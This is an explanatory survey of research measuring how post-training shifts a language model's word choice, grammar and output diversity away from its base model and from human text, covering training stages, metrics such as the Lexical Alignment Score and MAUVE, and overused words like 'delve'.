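# How far post-training moves a language model's vocabulary and style away from its pretraining text

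## What are pretraining and post-training, and what should a chat model be compared with?

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of mostly human-written text, called the pretraining corpus. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into a chat model, which answers questions and follows instructions (many papers call it an "instruct model"). Post-training also changes which words the model favours, how it builds sentences, and how much its answers to the same question vary. Measuring the size of that change requires a baseline to compare the chat model with, and there is more than one reasonable choice.

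### Making a base model

In pretraining, the model processes a passage from the corpus and outputs probabilities for the next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that the actual next token gets a slightly higher probability. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model that can continue almost any kind of text in roughly the manner in which it began.

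*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in unusual detail for the Olmo family of models (spelled OLMo before version 3) from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute. Ai2 pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. Two shorter rounds followed, one on 100 billion tokens of selected material and one on long documents.

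A base model continues the text it is given rather than responding to it as a message from a user. If the text is half a news story, it writes the other half. If the text is a question, it may answer it or write more questions, because exam papers contain lists of questions. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human texts from many genres. The base models continued the texts. The chat models tended to treat the passage as a task and would answer questions in it, summarise it or rate it, so the researchers had to add an explicit request to continue in the same style.

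### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text is now a prompt followed by an example answer. This trains the model to imitate the answer, including its wording.

People can write SFT examples, but other models wrote most of Olmo 3's. Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, had about 2.3 million SFT examples. Roughly two thirds of the prompts were mathematics or coding problems, and under 4% came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The answers came mainly from two Chinese reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the Olmo team removed those that failed correctness checks or were too repetitive. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that SFT for Olmo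 3 Instruct, the version that answers directly, started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). It used about 2.2 million examples, with answers from several sources including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. So some of what looks like the effect of post-training on Olmo is the style of another company's chat model, which Olmo learned to imitate.

The next stage, preference tuning, uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Training usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the chat model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier version. The weaker the penalty, the further a slight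 preference among raters can move the wording. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Despite the "human" in RLHF, many open models get their preferences from machines. A language model judged the answers for OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, two earlier Ai2 releases. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took 200,000 prompts and had the large model Qwen3 32B write the "preferred" answers and the tiny Qwen3 0.6B write the "rejected" ones. They relied on the large model being better, so nobody judged the individual pairs. The contrast between the answers mattered more than the good answers themselves. Further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered a development model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. They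 wanted better reasoning, but DPO presumably also reinforces any other consistent difference between the two Qwen models' prose, in length, layout or vocabulary.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a group of answers to one prompt and a program scores each. In Olmo 3 the training signal for answer *i* is its score minus the group's average:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

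Training makes answers with a positive A_i more probable and answers with a negative A_i less probable. For mathematics, the score is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For code, the score depends on test cases, and for instructions it depends on whether the answer meets every stated constraint, such as a word limit. None of these checks measures style as such.

However, about a fifth of the prompts in the Think model's reinforcement learning were general chat. Qwen3 32B scored the responses to these from 0 to 1, so taste still influenced the training. Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty at this stage, so nothing explicitly penalized the model for drifting away from the earlier model's wording.

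### Sampling and temperature

A trained model outputs probabilities, and separate software turns them into text by picking a token, adding it to the passage and running the model again. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. If the model assigns probability p to a token, then at temperature T the software draws that token with probability proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 1 the draws follow the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at T = 0 the software always picks the most likely one.

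Temperature can greatly change word counts without any further training. If a model gives "shows" a 55% probability and "suggests" 45%, both appear about equally often at temperature 1. At 0.5 the split is 60 to 40, and at 0 "suggests" never appears.

Researchers use different temperature settings, which makes figures from different studies hard to compare. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) used temperature 0 so that others could reproduce its outputs exactly. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model, although the recommended setting for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0. Milička and colleagues used both 0 and 1.

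### Three things to compare with

The pretraining corpus seems the natural thing to compare a chat model with, since the model learned to write from it. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) made this comparison by counting 24 features of style in samples of 100,000 corpus documents and in 1,000 outputs from each model. On average, the small OLMo-1B base model used these features at 8 times the corpus rate, and its chat version used them at 105 times the corpus rate. These averages are less informative than they seem, because most of the chat figure comes from one feature, section headings, which appeared about 2,100 times as often as in the corpus.

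A corpus holds novels, forum threads and product pages, while the prompts people give a chat model mostly call for explanation. So a model that used headings as often as human writers of explanations do would still show a large overuse ratio. Mahapatra calls this context shift. Mahapatra also concludes that chat training does not make the divergence worse, because none of four base–chat pairs showed a statistically significant difference. Four pairs and a very lopsided average are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially as the average rose in three of the pairs.

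One can remove the context problem by giving the model an opening from the corpus and comparing its continuation with the original. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, did this for OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three model families with public training data. Their main measure can be read as the effective number of distinguishable continuations of an opening. For OLMo, with openings of three to five tokens, the corpus scored 339. The model scored 297 when it sampled from its full probabilities and 219 when it always took the most likely token. A model that had learned its corpus perfectly would match the corpus score under full sampling, but all three families fell short by roughly 8 to 12%. The gap persisted in larger models and longer passages, though it shrank as the opening grew. So a base model's output differs from its corpus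 even before post-training.

Most pretraining corpora are also secret, so researchers have to use a substitute. Mahapatra used the Pile, a public collection, for every model whose own corpus is unreleased. The choice of substitute can change whether a word looks overused. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares word frequencies in four public web corpora and finds that even the two most similar differ by 15 times the largest gap between random halves of a single corpus.

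Researchers usually compare a chat model with matched human text. Juzek and colleagues took 42,000 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and cut each near the middle. They used the first half as the prompt and the second half as the human reference, which kept topic, genre and position in the text fixed. Milička and colleagues did the same with longer texts and also compared the two human halves with each other. The later parts of the English texts read as more informational and less conversational, so some shift is normal even when a human writes both halves.

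The method has costs. Continuing an abstract is not what people usually ask of a chat model, and the models have very probably trained on some of the abstracts. Nor can a comparison with human text alone show where a difference came from. That takes the third reference point, the base model's own output on the same prompts, and it can change the answer completely. For any word,

chat − human = (chat − base) + (base − human)

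Juzek and colleagues measured how often each word appeared at least once in a 50-word window, averaged over six model families. "Suggest" appeared in more windows of model text than of human text, by 9.6 percentage points for the base models and 9.3 for the chat models, so post-training barely changed its overuse on average. The chat models overused "furthermore" by 7.7 points and the base models by at most 2, so most of that overuse arose after pretraining.

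The two yardsticks can also give different results for whole models. In five of the six families, the chat model was closer overall to the human text than its own base model was, but in four of the six the base model was closer when only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were counted. Temperature 0 may partly explain this, since a base model spreads its probability more widely and loses more when only the top token is kept. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which documents the corpora behind Milička and colleagues' benchmark, covers longer texts from many genres and temperatures of both 0 and 1. It reports that base models generally matched human style better than chat models did.

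The right comparison for measuring how far post-training moves a model is its base model, because both share the same pretraining. But the base model is not a clean sample of human writing. More than half of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's second round of base training come from datasets that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, mostly text that other language models wrote or rewrote. About 14% of the total consists of instruction examples and reasoning traces, which the team included to prepare the model for post-training. The filter that selected good web pages was also trained partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good text. A recent base model has therefore already moved some way towards the chat style, and comparing it with the chat model misses that earlier shift. Milička and colleagues included OpenAI's old davinci-002 for this reason, likening it to "pre-nuclear steel",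 which was made before the atomic tests and carries no fallout.

### What closed models put out of reach

A base–chat comparison needs a base model, but the leading companies do not publish base versions of their current flagship models. Juzek and colleagues had to leave out ChatGPT, the most popular assistant, because OpenAI has released no base version since GPT-4. From GPT-5 on, users also cannot set the temperature to 0. Some models with downloadable weights also lack a public base version, including Qwen3 32B, which generated much of Olmo 3's preference data.

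Meta's Llama and the early models from the French company Mistral come in both versions, so researchers can compare a model before and after post-training. But they can't see the training data or, usually, the steps in between. OLMo makes both available. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists the released material as including the weights, the full training data, the code, the logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints, and Olmo 3 adds data and a checkpoint for every stage. This openness allowed Karouzos and colleagues to follow 13 models along three routes from a single base. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire had also used the open post-training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

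The same few models therefore recur in this research. *Answering in the User's Variety* (October 2026) takes its open checkpoints from OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Tülu and Zephyr (a chat model built on Mistral). The supply of open models is still growing, but the new ones are small. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) announces five more fully open base models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters (individual weights).

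Most of the controlled evidence therefore comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, often post-trained on data that larger chat models wrote. The companies' flagship models are far larger, and their post-training data is private. Outsiders can still compare these models with human text, as Milička and colleagues did with versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. This comparison measures the total distance from human writing, but only the companies can measure how much of that distance post-training caused.

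## How is the distance between a base model and a chat model measured?

A base model and its chat version can differ in their words, their grammar and the range of answers they give to one prompt. Researchers measure these separately, and a model can change a lot on one measure and very little on another. Rare words, text length and sampling settings also affect each measure differently, so two studies of the same pair of models can disagree about how much changed.

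### Words

The simplest measure is the overuse ratio, which divides a word's frequency in the model's text by its frequency in the reference text. Since the two texts differ in length, researchers first convert counts to occurrences per million words (opm):

opm(w) = count(w) / total words × 1,000,000

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares word frequencies in text from the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Both models continued 9,853 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The base model produced 2.3 million words and the chat model 2.2 million. "Nuanced" rose the most, from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the chat model's, an increase of more than 8,300%.

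That percentage is so large because the base model hardly ever used "nuanced". Its rate of 0.6 per million comes to about 1.4 occurrences in 2.3 million words, so it used the word once or twice, while the chat model used it about 113 times. The increase is too large to be due to chance, but the ratio is close to arbitrary, since it would have halved if the base model had used the word twice instead of once.

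Of the 19 words in Juzek and Ward's table of the largest increases, 14 have the same base-model rate of 0.6 per million. They include "theanine", a compound found in tea, and "radar", up about 2,590%. Juzek and Ward traced "radar" to several abstracts about radar, where the chat model repeated the word and the base model did not. They kept only differences that passed a chi-square test, but that test treats every occurrence as independent, so about 36 uses of "radar" in a handful of continuations count as 36 separate pieces of evidence.

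Juzek and colleagues designed their 2026 measures to avoid this. They reduce each word to its dictionary form and part of speech (together, a lemma), so that "delved" and "delves" count as one item. From each continuation they take a window of 50 lemmas and record only whether the item appears in it. The window sits at the same relative position in the human, base and chat versions of an abstract. The item's windowed document prevalence is the share of windows that contain it, with a small adjustment that keeps it from being exactly zero:

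ℓ(w) = (c(w) + ½) / (R + 1)

Here c(w) is the number of windows that contain item w, and R is the number of prompts. A continuation adds at most one to c(w), even if it repeats "radar" ten times, and a long continuation has no more chances to add to the count than a short one.

A word's Lexical Alignment Score (LAS) is the share of model windows that contain it minus the share of human windows that contain it. A word in 18% of model windows and 10% of human windows scores 0.08, and a word in 7% of model windows and 10% of human windows scores −0.03.

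Subtracting avoids the extreme scores that ratios can produce, but it makes large relative changes in rare words hard to see. At 51.4 per million, "nuanced", the top word by ratio, would appear in at most about 0.26% of 50-word windows, so its difference score could not exceed about 0.003, whereas "suggest" scores 0.093. Juzek and colleagues acknowledge that their scores favour common words and suggest using the logarithm of the prevalence ratio to catch rare ones. It makes sense to look at both the difference and the ratio.

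They also score whole texts by taking the root mean square of the LAS values of their words. Human text doesn't score zero on this scale, because it also contains words like "the" and "suggest". In a check on 8,400 further abstracts, human text scored 0.0304 and the models' text scored between 0.0304 and 0.0346.

The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) brings in the base model as well. With H, B and C for a word's prevalence in human, base and chat text:

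TPS = min(C − H, C − B) − max(0, B − H)

Suppose a word occurs in 10% of human windows, 12% of base windows and 20% of chat windows. The chat model exceeds the human text by 0.10 and the base model by 0.08, and the base model exceeds the human text by 0.02. The score is therefore min(0.10, 0.08) − 0.02 = 0.06. Changing only the base model's figure shows how the formula behaves:

| Human | Base | Chat | Rise from base to chat | TPS |
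|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 20% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 18% | 20% | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| 10% | 5% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In the first row, post-training added 0.08, which already excludes the base model's own overuse. TPS then subtracts that overuse, 0.02, again. It is therefore a cautious way to rank words that post-training probably made more frequent, but it doesn't measure how much overuse post-training added. Despite its name, TPS also doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because C − B covers every change between the base model and the finished chat model, including supervised fine-tuning.

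### Whole distributions

Word scores produce long lists. Someone who wants one number for a pair of models can count every pair of adjacent words in each model's text, turn the counts into two probability distributions P and Q, and calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

D(P‖M) is the sum, over all word pairs x, of P(x) × log₂(P(x) / M(x)). It measures how badly M predicts text drawn from P. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the two texts use every word pair equally often and 1 if they have no pair in common. P and Q are each compared with their average, M, because many pairs occur in only one of the texts, and comparing P with Q directly would mean dividing by zero. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from their one-word answers, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence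 partly for this reason.

Two samples from the same source never match exactly, so the distance is above zero even when nothing has changed. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports this noise for single words. Random halves of its 8.5-billion-token samples differed by 0.0002 to 0.0003 bits, and halves of a 1.27-billion-token corpus differed by 0.0015 bits. The noise must be far larger in a comparison of base and chat models, which usually uses a few million words, and where each word pair occurs much less often than a single word. The distance between two models is therefore hard to interpret without the distance between two halves of the same model's output. It also doesn't show which word pairs changed, or whether style or subject matter caused the change.

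Another approach measures how much of a text already exists in human writing. For each word of a continuation, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) finds the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a large index of web text from before 2023. The average length of these runs is called the overlap density. In all five genres tested, it was highest for human continuations and lowest for chat models, with base models in between. But a model that recites a web page scores very high, and the human continuations may themselves be in the index.

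Anand and colleagues also measure the distance with AI-text detectors. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of chat continuations and 9.2% of base continuations as AI-written. The two kinds of text are therefore easy to tell apart, but these rates don't show how they differ, and a rate so close to 100% can't be used to rank chat models by how far they have moved from their base models.

MAUVE, another whole-distribution measure, compares texts by meaning rather than exact words. It converts each text to an embedding (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other), sorts the embeddings into bins and compares how human and model texts fill them. A higher score means a closer match. A model can't score high by producing only the most typical human messages, because the other bins would stay empty. The drawback is that it is hard to tell what each bin represents. In *Pretrained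 Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 at imitating human messages from Reddit and from two collections of chatbot conversations, while chat models scored substantially lower.

All of these methods need samples of text. If the models' weights are open and there are few possible answers, one can read the probabilities directly instead. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) did this for 15 pairs of models choosing a whole number from a fixed range. In one pair, with 30 numbers to choose from, the base model's most likely choice was 17, with a probability of 0.178, while the chat model gave 15 a probability of 0.993. This method has no sampling noise, but it doesn't work for essays because there are too many possible essays to list.

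### Grammar

Biber features are 67 grammatical and lexical items that a program can count, such as past-tense verbs, split infinitives, adjectives before nouns, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, like "reliance"). In 1988 Biber found that many of them rise and fall together across kinds of text, and grouped them into six dimensions. The first dimension runs from involved text, such as conversation, to informational text, such as a research paper. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature rates.

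Six scores are easier to interpret than 67, but averaging them over a mixed corpus can hide how individual texts changed. When Milička and colleagues plotted the base version of GPT-3.5 Turbo against the chat version text by text, the shift clearly depended on genre. In some of the chat model's failures, texts that should have differed had nearly the same score.

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, combine all 67 features into one distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They treat each text as a point with 67 coordinates and use a function k that is close to 1 for two texts with nearly the same coordinates and close to 0 for two that are far apart. Then:

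MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(model, model) − 2 × average k(human, model)

If the model's texts are mixed in among the human ones, the terms cancel. If they form a separate cluster, the last term shrinks and the distance grows. The distance also grows if the model's texts match the human averages but are all alike, which a comparison of averages would miss. As a baseline, Nieth and colleagues repeatedly compared two sets of 600 human texts. The distance between them almost never exceeded about 0.0025, and every model they tested was further than that from human text.

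The features become stable only at around 400 tokens, so many ordinary chatbot answers are too short to use. Biber's list also leaves out headings, bullet points, emoji, and rhetorical habits such as denying one thing in order to assert another. Since Nieth and colleagues fix k separately for each kind of writing, a distance for news can't be compared with a distance for conversation.

### Variety

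The measures described so far compare one body of text with another. Measuring variety, or how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other, requires several answers per prompt. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt and calculated four scores.

The first, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), measures lexical diversity. An n-gram is a run of n tokens. If the 16 answers contain T n-grams in total, of which U are different, and the model's vocabulary has V tokens, then:

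EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

EAD's denominator is the number of different items expected from T random draws when all V items are equally likely. Karouzos and colleagues average the score over n from 1 to 5. The adjustment should make long and short answers comparable, because longer text repeats itself more, but some of the length effect remains. The adjustment does little when T is much smaller than V. With 3,000 n-grams and a vocabulary of 100,000, the denominator is about 2,955, so EAD is nearly the plain share of different n-grams, U/T. Real text also repeats common words far more than random draws would.

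Karouzos and colleagues measure semantic diversity with embeddings. They compute one for each answer, average the cosine similarity of every pair (1 if two embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated), and subtract that average from 1. A result near 0 means that the answers all mean roughly the same thing, as far as the embeddings capture meaning.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It divides the 16-by-16 table of similarities by 16, takes the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1, and calculates:

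Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Sixteen identical answers score 1 and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. If the answers fall into two equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated across them, the score is 2. The score is easier to picture than a cosine distance, but it adds no independent evidence because both come from the same embeddings.

Finally, the contradiction score uses a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, average over both directions, and subtract the overall average from 1. A score near 0 means the answers imply each other, 1 means they are neutral, and anything above 1 means they contradict each other on balance. The classifier handles single sentences, so the method pairs the first sentence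 of one answer with the first of the other, and so on. Two answers that make the same points in a different order may therefore look unrelated. A model can also score high either because it represents several opinions or because it is incoherent, and the score doesn't show which.

These scores can move in opposite directions. For short stories, EAD rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A claim that post-training "reduces diversity" is therefore incomplete unless the measure is specified. Answer quality also matters, because some of a base model's variety comes from mistakes. Where a program could check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues also measured the distance among only the correct ones.

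Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, argue that n-grams capture only surface patterns and that embeddings miss patterns unlike those in their training data. They give a separate base model a set of answers one after another and measure the surprisal of the last one, in bits per byte, given the earlier ones. If the answers repeat a pattern, the surprisal falls. It would stay high for random noise, so they multiply it by a second term that is low when the individual answers are implausible.

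Khoriaty and colleagues tested the new score on sets of answers that people had written to be either varied or repetitive. In the task where the score did best, the best single cut-off sorted 84.6% of the sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for an older measure based on sentence embeddings. The new score also depends on the model that computes it. One scoring model gave a scrambled set of answers a higher diversity score than a coherent set, the opposite of what they intended.

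### Choices that create or hide a difference

Even a good measure can give a misleading result if researchers test the two models under different conditions, or under shared conditions that suit only one of them.

The most important choice in measuring this distance is probably the task. Continuing a human text suits base models, but the text gives both models a style to copy. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) scored text from the SmolLM2 models on a scale where human writing scores near 1. When the models had human text to continue, nearly all the scores were close to 1. Without it, the base models' scores varied widely and the chat models' scores varied less. To avoid supplying a style, Nieth and colleagues described the text they wanted and let the model infer how to write it, but they had to leave out base models, which tend not to follow instructions.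 Experiments that include both kinds of model usually give them different prompts. Juzek and colleagues gave the base models only half an abstract, but gave the chat models an added instruction to reply only with the continuation, so the gap they measured includes the effect of that instruction.

The choice between sampling and greedy decoding (temperature 0) also affects the measurement. Greedy decoding exaggerates a model's slight preferences between words, and it can't be used to measure variety because it gives the same answer to a prompt every time. It also tends to make base models repeat themselves in a loop. To prevent this, Juzek and colleagues banned any repeat of a four-token sequence. They also made each model write at least 120 tokens, even if it would have stopped earlier. Both rules change the wording. The first, for example, blocks four-token phrases that a scientific abstract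 may have good reason to repeat.

The effect of temperature depends on the measure. When Karouzos and colleagues lowered their base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, EAD fell by 18%, embedding distance by 11% and the contradiction score by 3%. They conclude that temperature can't explain the much larger losses after post-training, which seems right. But their comparison understates the effect of temperature because they also changed how many tokens the model could choose from. At 1.0 the model sampled from the most likely tokens making up 70% of the probability, and at 0.6 from those making up 95%. The issue is smaller for grammar. Nieth and colleagues note that sampling settings have no systematic effect on Biber's dimensions. Temperature is also a poor proxy for meaningful variety, and Khoriaty and colleagues give little weight to a benchmark that labels answers as diverse only because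 they were sampled at a higher temperature.

Chat models often write longer texts than people do, which inflates any raw count. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), the model texts averaged 466 words and the human texts 273. The model texts contained 90% more distinct words, but the gap was 12% when distinct words were counted in a moving window of fixed size. Researchers usually correct for length by using fixed windows, cutting every text to the same length, or keeping only outputs of similar length. Anand and colleagues used the last method, keeping outputs within 20% of the length of the human continuation. This method discards a model's longest outputs, so it may remove part of the effect under study. Karouzos and colleagues report that length did not predict diversity, but they compared tasks after averaging over all 13 models, so length could still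 have an effect when a base model and a chat model do the same task.

Repetition loops can make a base model look less varied than it is, because a paragraph repeated ten times adds hardly any new n-grams. Loops may explain some of the low EAD of the Olmo base model's stories. Anand and colleagues filtered looping text out of the base outputs and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 help pick sound ones. They call this conservative, but it could also widen the gap, since a selected base output may look more human to a detector than a typical one.

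Using one language model to clean another's text carries a similar risk. Juzek and Ward told GPT-4o to remove commentary and return the cleaned abstract, but did not forbid rephrasing. If GPT-4o rephrased anything, it may have added words it tends to overuse. For the 2026 study, Juzek and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to make only deletions, and applied the same rules to the human text. But the deletions included openings such as "Certainly, here is" and remarks addressed to the reader, which are among the clearest marks of a chat model, so the cleaned text understates the difference in style.

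The test text may also have been in the pretraining corpus, as some of the PubMed abstracts very probably were. Juzek and colleagues expect such overlap to bring the models, especially base models, closer to the human text, but consider it less likely to explain the gap between base and chat models. However, if post-training makes a model less likely to reproduce memorized text, the chat model will move away from the human wording for that reason alone, and the measure will count this as a change of style. Post-training data can also overlap with the test text. Karouzos and colleagues looked for shared 13-word sequences and found negligible overlap for nine of their 15 tasks and 7 to 30% for the other six. The drop in variety followed the same pattern in both groups of tasks.

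## Which words and phrases become more common?

Interest in chat models' vocabulary began with "delve". After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, "delve" and many other words suddenly became more common in scientific abstracts. Kobak and colleagues (2024) listed 291 of them in a study of "excess vocabulary". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) tracked word frequencies in 26.7 million PubMed abstracts. "Delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024, and "underscores" rose from 4.5 to 45.2.

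A word can suddenly become more common for reasons other than language models, as "omicron" did. It was one of about 7,300 words that became significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. Juzek and Ward worked down from the largest increases until they had 50 words whose increase had no obvious explanation. To see which of these ChatGPT-3.5 overuses, they had it summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and then write new abstracts from the summaries. It used 21 of the 50 words significantly more often than the original abstracts did. "Delves", for example, appeared 183 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts, but between 0.3 and 3.2 times per million in four collections of human text that included PubMed and Wikipedia. So the model was probably not just reproducing the word frequencies of its pretraining corpus.

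To see whether post-training causes such overuse, they used Meta's Llama, which has a public base version, for their 2025 study.

### What changed in Llama

In the comparison of Llama 3.2 3B's base and chat versions that Juzek and Ward made with PubMed abstracts, "nuanced" heads the list of increases, mostly because the base model hardly used it. Several words further down are better evidence, because the base model used them a little more often:

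| Word | Base model, per million | Chat model, per million | Ratio (from unrounded rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 33 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 32 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 17 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 | 16 |

The full table also lists "nuance" as a verb, at 39 per million in the chat model's text, but these are presumably more instances of "nuanced" tagged as the wrong part of speech. "Firstly" and "secondly" probably rose together because the chat model often sets out its points in order, so part of this change in vocabulary comes from a change in how the text is organised.

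The chat model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts. The increases are too large to be mostly a correction of a shortage of ordinary scientific words in the base model, which would have left many of the 814 at or below the human rate. The result also suggests that a base model's text can be used in place of human text to find overused words. Of 32 words that other researchers had described as typical of AI, 28 were more common in the chat model's text than in the base model's.

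The list of 814 words includes only those that became more common after post-training. It omits words that the base model overused and post-training cut back, so it can't show whether the base model or the post-trained model is closer to human text overall. Juzek and Ward attributed the increases to human feedback, then tested whether raters prefer text containing such words.

### The same comparison in six families

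The 2026 study by Juzek and colleagues, which counts movement in both directions, covers base and chat versions of Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi, all with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Overall, the chat model was closer to human text in five of the six families. But for content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), the base model was closer in four, and the chat models' advantage shrank in the other two. Llama was the overall exception. Its score moved away from the human level, from 0.0331 for the base model to 0.0338 for the chat model, while Falcon's fell from 0.0346 to 0.0306, almost to the human level. The 2025 study happened to use Llama, the one family in which post-training seems to move the whole vocabulary away from human text, although it used a smaller and slightly later model.

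Both results can hold because the overall score averages over every word in the text, and grammatical words make up a large part of any text. Suppose they make up half, and a base model's average squared difference from human usage is 16 for grammatical words and 6 for content words, in arbitrary units. The overall average is then 11. If post-training lowers the 16 to 10 and raises the 6 to 8, the overall average falls to 9, so the chat model is closer to human text overall even though its use of content words is further from human usage.

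The lists of overused words suggest that something like this happened. The figures below are averages over the six families, and give the percentage points by which the share of 50-word windows containing a word exceeded the human share:

| Most overused by base models | Points | Most overused by chat models | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| result | 13.2 | these | 16.2 |
| that | 12.7 | to (before a verb) | 12.3 |
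| be | 12.7 | suggest | 9.3 |
| suggest | 9.6 | finding | 8.0 |
| also | 9.4 | this | 7.8 |
| the | 7.9 | the | 7.8 |
| than | 6.0 | a | 7.7 |
| significantly | 4.8 | furthermore | 7.7 |

"Be" covers "is", "was" and "were", so it is one of the most frequent items in any English text, and its overuse strongly affects the overall score. In the chat models, it drops out of the top 20, so its excess must have fallen below 6 points. The excess of "that" halved to 6.5. The new overuse of "these" and "to" offsets some of these gains. The published lists show only part of where the improvement came from, because they leave out underused words, which also affect the score.

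Among content words, the base models heavily overused a few, mainly "result", "suggest" and "also". Their fifth most overused content word, "show", was only 3.4 points above the human level. The chat models' excess was spread over many more words, including "research", "additionally", "highlight", "potential", "crucial" and "enhance". Their twentieth most overused content word, "strategy", was still 4.4 points above the human level. The large number of moderately overused words makes chat models' prose recognisable, even when its total distance from human text has gone down.

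The words on the base models' list also seem to suit sentences that report a result, while those on the chat models' list suit sentences that explain why a result matters. For example, "The results also suggest that the risk is significantly higher than in controls" would use nearly every word on the base models' list. The chat models' list fits a sentence such as "These findings highlight the crucial role of early treatment and could lead to new strategies". If so, much of the shift in wording is a shift in what the models write about, and replacing individual words with plainer synonyms would not undo it.

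Two experimental settings may have exaggerated both patterns. Temperature 0 favours stock sentences, which would help explain why the same seven words ("be", "that", "result", "suggest", "also", "the" and "than") are in the top ten of all six base models. Chat models that finished their abstract early had to keep writing to reach the 120-token minimum, and may have added more conclusions.

"Delve" is missing from these top lists because the score favours common words, as the previous section explained. The chat models still use it, and they overused 240 of the 291 words on Kobak and colleagues' list, so small open models from several companies share the vocabulary habits first noticed in ChatGPT.

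### Set phrases and figurative language

A set phrase such as "have a word with" consists of very common words, so a list of single words can miss an increase in its use. *BehaviorBox* (2025) comes closest to a before-and-after test of such phrases. It compares how well base and post-trained models predict existing text, using perplexity, which rises when a model assigns lower probabilities to the words that actually come next. Post-training raised perplexity for both models tested, by more than 4 for Llama 2 7B and by nearly 3 for the DPO version of OLMo 7B.

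Both post-trained models predicted conversational phrases and common multi-word constructions better than their base models did. OLMo's DPO version was better at predicting words in "have a word with" and "so much the", while its base model was better at some names and at particular words, such as "genus" in descriptions of fish. In the Llama pair, the chat version did better in 17 of the 26 kinds of context that separated the two models, although its overall score was worse. Post-training seems to raise the probability a model gives to the usual continuation of a familiar phrase and lower the probability it gives to words that are harder to guess. This should lead it to complete more set phrases once they have begun, but perplexity on existing text doesn't measure how often the model would begin one.

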